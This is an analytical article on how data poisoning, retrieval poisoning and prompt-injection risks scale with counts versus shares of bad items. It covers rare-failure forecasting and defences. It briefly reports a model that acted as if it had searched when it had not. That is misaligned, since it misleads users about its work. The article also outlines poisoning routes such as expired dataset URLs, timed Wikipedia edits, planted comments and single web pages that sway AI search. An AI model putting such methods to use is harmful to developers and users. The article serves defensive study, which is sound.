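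Dishonest votes shift a new model's score the most because it has the fewest votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. On Arena's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. If a model has won half of 1,000 comparisons with equal opponents, adding 100 wins raises its score by about 32 points. If it has won half of 72,000, adding 100 wins raises its score by about half a point.

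### When a small change decides something

Half a point can matter when the leaders are close. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena with 1,507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A 2-point lead means the leader should win 50.3% of direct comparisons. The leader had 27,189 votes, so about 160 extra losses to equal opponents would have erased its lead. The margins of error were 5 and 4 points, and Arena treats differences within them as ties. In the week of 16–22 November, IT之家 reported a 7-point gap between the top two, but only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth.

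A threshold can make a small leak matter in the same way. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it responds safely to at least 475 of 500 test requests (95%), and that without a leak it would respond safely to 470 (94%), five too few. If 25 requests chosen at random leak and the model then handles all of them safely, it gains only 1.5 safe responses on average, because it would have handled most of those requests safely anyway. A random leak would have to include about 83 requests to add five safe responses on average. But if the leaked requests are all among the 30 that the model would otherwise fail, a leak of five is enough.

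A leak in a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look more capable than it is, so the developer may needlessly delay a release or add safeguards.

The standard error in the release example is about 1 point, so chance alone could also make the model pass. If the developer required the score to exceed 95% by two standard errors, the model would need 485 safe responses. The smallest leak that could cause a wrong release would then be 15 requests instead of 5.

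## When is one bad input or retrieved document enough?

One bad input is enough when a single failure does irreversible harm. The number of inputs then matters as much as the failure rate, and a model that passed every test can still fail in use. One bad document can be enough when a system retrieves documents before answering, because it uses only a few from a collection that may hold millions.

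### Rare failures and many inputs

Suppose that each of Q independent inputs causes a failure with probability p. The expected number of failures is pQ, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^Q

If p is one in a million, the figures are:

| Inputs (Q) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

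Real inputs are often not independent, and when failures cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula implies. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask 1,000 questions, and that a model fails on every question from one person in a million and never fails for anyone else. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, which is the chance that the group includes such a person.

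The chance can also be higher than the formula implies, for example when an attacker remembers what has failed. Someone who guesses a three-digit code at random has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 tries, but is certain to find it if they never repeat a guess.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes failures

If a customer-service chatbot wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, serving ten times as many customers multiplies both the wrong refusals and the people helped by ten, so the rate is enough to judge whether the chatbot is worth using. If a single failure could cause an irreversible disaster, what matters is the expected number of failures over the whole deployment. Keeping that number at 0.01 over a billion inputs requires a failure rate of one in 100 billion.

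Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a similar distinction in *Low stakes alignment*, calling a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Developers then need to care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He proposed solving this case first because developers wouldn't have to anticipate every unusual situation. A system might handle a new kind of input badly for a while, but retraining would correct it before the losses became serious. The main remaining task would be to find a good training objective.

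His formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to roughly

ρk√T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can train on the result. When T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ equals that whole value and the limit does not rule out losing all of it.

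Christiano acknowledges that the proof relies on convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, but he expects a similar result to hold for them. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can be dangerous collectively, because a situation could deteriorate through many small steps that nobody understands.

In *low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover raises another objection by imagining a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, none harmful alone, so retraining might correct none of the first 99 steps. Christiano's formal definition would make this case high-stakes, because the hundredth decision alone could be catastrophic. However, a developer who had seen only the first 99 steps could easily mistake it for a low-stakes case.

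### One failure in many attempts

Ordinary testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in 100 billion. Even if every test passes, a developer needs about 3/p independent tests to rule out a rate above p with 95% confidence, which here means 300 billion tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling infeasible even for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

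Attackers make the problem harder. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. Willison (2026), a software developer, warned that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. By the 3/p rule, those failures rule out success rates above 0.05%, but only for attempts of the same kind.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one later. The share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer in k samples can therefore be much higher than the share of answers that are harmful. Suppose that 1% of all answers to 100 prompts are harmful. If every prompt has a 1% rate, taking 100 samples of each will produce at least one harmful answer for about 63 prompts. If one prompt always produces a harmful answer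 and the others never do, the number stays at one regardless of the number of samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the way average success grows with k depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They compared a single answer, built from the likeliest token at each step, with 10,000 random samples per request:

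| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and the last column is very sensitive to its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would have at least one answer labelled harmful. In the study of backdoored agents, success rates were also much higher per prompt, with 32 answers each, than per answer.

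Repeated attacks on one model can be far from independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts on them mostly failed.

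A low success rate can still produce many successful attacks. In a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, participants made about 271,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Even at 0.5%, an attacker can expect five successes in 1,000 attempts.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

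Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risks of a large deployment from a small test, even if no test answer was harmful:

1. They estimate the probability, p, that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, even if p is tiny.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such high scores are.
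4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the prompts become ten times rarer. A straight-line extrapolation keeps halving it, which gives a forecast of 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who sampled 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failure, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts should include about one that fails at least 10% of the time.

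Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

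Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

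They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt i has its own probability pᵢ:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_Q)

This overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to fail. But the simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests and contained the same mix of prompts. A real deployment may involve billions of prompts, some from attackers who adapt to the model.

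### Where the forecasts fail

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare, risky kind of input. A kind that makes up 0.32% of all inputs appears in only about 13% of random samples of 44, but in about 94% of random samples of 891, so the line fitted to the smaller sample usually describes only the common inputs. Even when the test includes every kind of input, the forecast can be too low if risk rises faster than the straight line among the rarest prompts.

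On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. The behaviour was mild (an answer that began with an offensive word), but the result is much less reassuring than the 34% Jones and colleagues found with generated prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum then trained a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error of the forecasts on the toxic prompts to about a third. Failures can become easier to forecast without becoming rarer. In an early version of a test where the model had to keep a password secret, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum added constraints to the training to prevent this.

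A forecast also needs accurate probabilities for individual prompts. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate them by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correcting for how much more likely that version was to give each answer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. They estimated that the worst of 25 rewordings of one request to Phi-4 raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from physics to the same kind of problem, but tests them only on a tiny model that writes children's stories.

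In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave after release by having them reply to the openings of past ChatGPT conversations. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated. But one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as forecast (35.2 per 100,000 replies against 1.7). The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software rather than to changes in what users asked.

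Failure rates also varied within a single deployment, often by more than they differed from one model to the next, although software updates may explain some of this. A single value of p can therefore mislead even if it was accurate at first. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The formula above gives a 9.5% chance that the simulation would include one.

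### Filling the top search results

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents or the web and passes only the top few results to the model. A bad document in the collection can affect the model's output without any training, unlike the single poisoned training example that is provably enough to backdoor some simple models.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported an attack success rate of 90% with five malicious texts for each target question, in collections of millions of texts. The systems in these experiments usually retrieve five documents, so the malicious texts can make up 100% of the retrieved text for a question even though they are only 0.00006% of a collection of 8.8 million passages.

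Good documents about the same question are the relevant clean data here, because they compete with the attacker's texts for retrieval. Adding documents on other subjects doesn't dilute the attack. The attacker also needs separate texts for each question. At five texts per question, attacking 1,000 unrelated questions would take 5,000 texts.

Later researchers reduced the count to one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a single text per question outperformed earlier attacks. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) gives results for two collections of very different sizes:

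| Collection | Questions with the bad document in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 361,000 passages | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 8.8 million passages | 81.3% | 54.8% |

The second collection is about 24 times as large, but the success rate is only 2.7 points lower. The two collections had different questions, so this isn't a controlled test of size, but the result is hard to reconcile with a threat that depends on bad documents' share of the whole collection.

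Even a large share of poisoned documents can be harmless if the search doesn't retrieve them. In *RAGuard* (2026), an attack designed for searches that match by meaning had a success rate of zero against a standard keyword search when 5–20% of the collection was poisoned, and 1.1% at 30%. An attacker who designed documents for keyword search might do better.

Defences try to reduce the bad share of what the model reads, or its influence:

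- **Retrieving more.** *GuardRAG* (2026) expands the search from five documents to ten before filtering them. Five bad documents then make up half of the results instead of all of them, provided that the extra five are good.
- **Answering separately.** RobustRAG, as *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes it, isolates the documents from one another and then combines the results. Like other forms of voting, this should work best when bad documents are a minority of those retrieved.
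- **Removing one at a time.** *RAGuard* has the model answer again without each document in turn, and looks for documents whose removal changes the answer. If several bad documents agree, removing one may change little.
- **Discarding clusters.** Some defences group similar documents and remove suspicious groups. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, found that this could lower attack success, but made the system substantially less useful on questions that depend on retrieved documents.

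In *SilentRetrieval*, combined defences cut the attack success rate to 25.6% but made answers take six times as long. The strongest combination cut it to 21.3%. Success rates may not be comparable across studies because each may define success differently. *GuardRAG* counts any response that contains the attacker's answer, which would include a response that mentions the answer only to reject it.

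An attacker on the open web needs to publish the least on topics that nobody else has written about. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes how he got both companies' chatbots to call him a champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists by publishing one page saying so on his own website. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for that topic, which makes it easy to dominate.

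*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. An attacker may avoid some of the competition from other pages by adding to a site that the tools already read. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that a 13-word Reddit comment led AI search agents to cite sources and companies of the attacker's choice in 38–62% of cases, according to Digitalic's *Bastano 13 parole a dirottare la ricerca AI verso le truffe* (2026).

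## How should a threat model or experiment state its numbers?

A threat model should state how many bad items must reach the system, how much relevant clean data counteracts them, and how many items an attacker would have to place for enough to get through. An experiment must vary m and N separately to show whether the outcome depends on the count or the share.

### Finding the unit in a new case

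An analyst who faces an unfamiliar threat can start with four questions:

1. What outcome counts as harm, and at what stage does it matter?
2. How does the system combine the items? It might average them, take a vote, train on them or pick out a few.
3. Which clean items bear on the same outcome, and how many are there?
4. What limits the attacker in practice: documents, accounts, devices, money or access?

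The analyst then asks what would happen if N doubled while m stayed the same. The count is the right unit if the attack would work as well as before, and the share is the right unit if the attacker would need twice as many bad items.

Whether an attacker needs a fixed number or a fixed proportion of the data as a dataset grows can depend on what the added data contain. Suppose an email provider receives a million reports a week on whether messages are spam, and blocks a sender when most reports about that sender's messages call them spam. If honest users send 400 reports against a fraudster, the fraudster needs 401 false reports to outvote them, which is about 0.04% of the total. If the provider gains another million weekly reports from similar users, the honest reports rise to 800 and the fraudster needs 801, which is still about 0.04%. If the added reports instead come from users in a country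 where the fraudster has never emailed anyone, 401 false reports are still enough, and they make up about 0.02% of the total.

If the provider accepts only one report per account about each sender, the fraudster is limited by the number of accounts, so the threat model should state the budget as 401 accounts. Real attackers have had larger budgets. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

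### What a filter has to achieve

If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and an attacker places 10,000, a filter has to catch more than 97.5% of them. In general, when k documents are enough and the attacker places m, the filter must catch a share greater than

1 − k/m

Against 100,000 documents, the requirement rises to 99.75%.

Suppose the filter catches just over 97.5% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion clean ones. It then discards a million clean documents, and staff who checked the discarded documents by hand would read about 100 clean ones for every poisoned one. A developer can usually spare 0.1% of its text, but the filter may remove some kinds of text more than others. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns that such filters can remove rare but valid examples and so make a model less accurate.

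A filter can remove a high percentage of the bad data and still fail. One that removes 95% of 10,000 poisoned documents leaves 500, which is enough for the gibberish backdoor, while one that removes half of 400 leaves 200, which may be too few. The number of poisoned documents left is therefore a better measure than the percentage removed, though the safe number is uncertain. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, and the researchers tested no number in between. A cautious developer would aim to leave no more than 100, which means removing at least 99% of 10,000.

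The number of documents a filter misses also varies by chance. If it catches each of 10,000 documents independently with a probability of 97.5%, it misses 250 on average, and at least that many about half the time. To cut the chance of missing 250 or more to 1%, it has to catch each document with a probability of about 97.9%. But documents from one attacker often resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none, and its average catch rate over past attacks is then a poor predictor of its catch rate on the next one.

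NIST notes that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it. If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned samples, a larger dataset makes them harder to find without making the attack less effective.

### How much planted text reaches a model

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways to guarantee that planted content enters a dataset. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so anyone who buys an expired address on the list can change what later users download. Other datasets include periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia, and an attacker can edit a page just before the site is copied, leaving moderators no time to undo the change.

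They studied both methods on ten popular datasets and knew of no real attack on such a dataset. As defences, they proposed copying pages in a random order or waiting until moderators had reviewed recent edits. They also added integrity checks to the most popular download tool so users could detect altered content.

Both methods depend on sources that the attacker knows a developer will use, and these can be a small part of the whole. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead asked how much text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would reach a model. They replaced comments in archived copies of web pages and ran the pages through Dolma 3's published filters, without posting anything on live sites:

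| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages for 250 to survive. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post closer to 6,000 comments.

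The last three filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments, so they were mostly rejecting weak pages rather than detecting poison.

An attacker could buy advertisements on a million web pages and still have an m of zero. Web pages load most advertisements separately, and Graf and colleagues found that the advertisers' content did not appear in the extracted text.

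The 250-document threshold may not apply to their case, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain only about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. The planted behaviour also matters, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

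Needing only a few poisoned documents doesn't make an attack easy. Websites may block automated posting in ways that aren't visible on an archived page, and a large developer's crawler and filters may differ from the public ones. Souly and colleagues add that the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model.

These obstacles don't grow with the dataset. If k documents have to survive and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs about k/p attempts, regardless of the dataset size N. If a developer enlarges the dataset by relaxing its filters, p rises and the attacker needs fewer attempts. Removing comments before training, as Graf and colleagues suggest, blocks this route almost completely at any dataset size.

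### An experiment that separates the two units

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples and varies how many of them are poisoned. In this invented table, the last two columns give the success rates to expect from the same number of poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000:

| Poisoned examples | Share of 10,000 | Measured success | Expected at 100,000 if the count decides | Expected at 100,000 if the share decides |
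|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 2% | 2% or less |
| 100 | 1% | 85% | 85% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99% | 99% | 85% |

The measured results fit "100 poisoned examples are enough" and "1% is enough" equally well. Runs with 100 poisoned examples among 100,000 would distinguish the two hypotheses, because the first predicts an 85% success rate and the second predicts 2%. More runs with 10,000 examples wouldn't distinguish them. Neither would a larger dataset with 1% poisoned, because the number of poisoned examples would grow too and both hypotheses would predict success.

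A good experiment tests every value of m with every value of N, as *SilentCall* did over a fourfold range of benign data. It also adds relevant and unrelated clean data in separate runs, since the two can have very different effects. Each combination needs several random seeds, because in *SilentCall* chance alone could determine whether a backdoor formed.

Training steps are harder to control, because a single pass through a larger dataset takes more steps, and the extra steps can mask the effect of dilution. The researcher can train on the small dataset for as many steps as on the large one, but the model then sees each poisoned example more often. Using larger batches for the large dataset would keep the number of steps equal but change how the poisoned examples are distributed across batches. No setup holds everything constant, so it is best to run more than one and check that the results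 agree.

Readers can restate a result in either unit if the researcher reports:

- m, N and the number of relevant clean examples, in both documents and tokens
- how many of the poisoned examples are distinct, and how often the model sees each one
- where in training the poison appears
- the batch size, learning rate and weight decay
- the outcome, and the stage at which the researcher measured it

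For one of the models that Souly and colleagues trained, such a statement might read: "At the end of pretraining, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens produced gibberish after the trigger if its training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not if it included 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, were scattered at random, and were seen once each."

The result need not be purely a count or purely a share. If an attack needs m₁ bad items in a dataset of size N₁ and m₂ in one of size N₂, the researcher can calculate

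b = log(m₂/m₁) / log(N₂/N₁)

The number needed then grows as Nᵇ over that range. A b of 0 means a fixed count, 1 means a fixed share, and 0.5 means growth with the square root of N, as in the coin-toss argument. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 to switch languages, the threshold stayed between 50 and 90 examples while the dataset grew a hundredfold, so b was between −0.13 and 0.13.

Full reporting can also rescue a study that used the less informative unit. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and set the poison at a fixed share of those tokens. The poison praised one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often a model found a statement that favoured the chosen company likelier than the same statement with the names swapped. Multiplying the shares by the dataset sizes gives the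 counts:

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |

At equal shares, the larger model's preference rose by about 8 points more. At nearly equal counts, the two models differed by less than 2 points, even though the shares differed tenfold. The other three model sizes broadly fit this pattern, with the effect levelling off at around 20 points. The count therefore predicts these results better than the share. But the larger models were also trained on larger datasets, so their faster learning may have offset some of the dilution.

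Repetition also complicates the comparison. Each run drew its poison from only 40 texts of roughly 50 tokens each, so the smallest dose in the table repeats every text about 13 times, and the largest about 1,400 times.

Results also depend on the stage of training at which they are measured. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a rise of 7.4 points remained after chatbot training in the smallest model, but only 2.6 in the largest, which had trained on 20 times as much poison. A threat model for a finished chatbot would be wrong if it used numbers from the end of pretraining.

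### What standards bodies and developers use

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mostly describes poisoning in terms of shares. Its attacker controls a "subset" of the training data, and it suggests that attacks on language models may be practical because they need "a relatively small portion of the total dataset". It comes closer to comparing poisoned data with the relevant clean data when it discusses attacks on one group of examples, where the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of that group.

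The taxonomy appeared in March 2025, seven months before the 250-document study, so its wording isn't a judgment of that result. Xander Davies, one of the taxonomy's six authors, also worked on the later study.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* doesn't give a poisoning budget as a count or a proportion. It recommends tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers and watching the training loss for signs of poisoning. Watching the loss may not help much, since it was almost identical in the *SilentCall* runs with and without a working backdoor. In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list this entry comes from.

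OWASP's separate guidance on development-time threats still recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. This is sound advice against random wrong labels and against broad changes in behaviour that good examples contradict. It conflicts with most of the evidence on backdoors, and in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data of the right kind made the trigger work. OWASP limits the advice to cases where the poisoned examples are few, but backdoor studies have found dilution ineffective in those cases.

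Anthropic has argued publicly for counts, calling percentage budgets "unrealistic" in its summary of the 250-document study. That criticism is about how researchers design experiments, and it doesn't commit the company to stating poisoning budgets as counts in its own risk reports.
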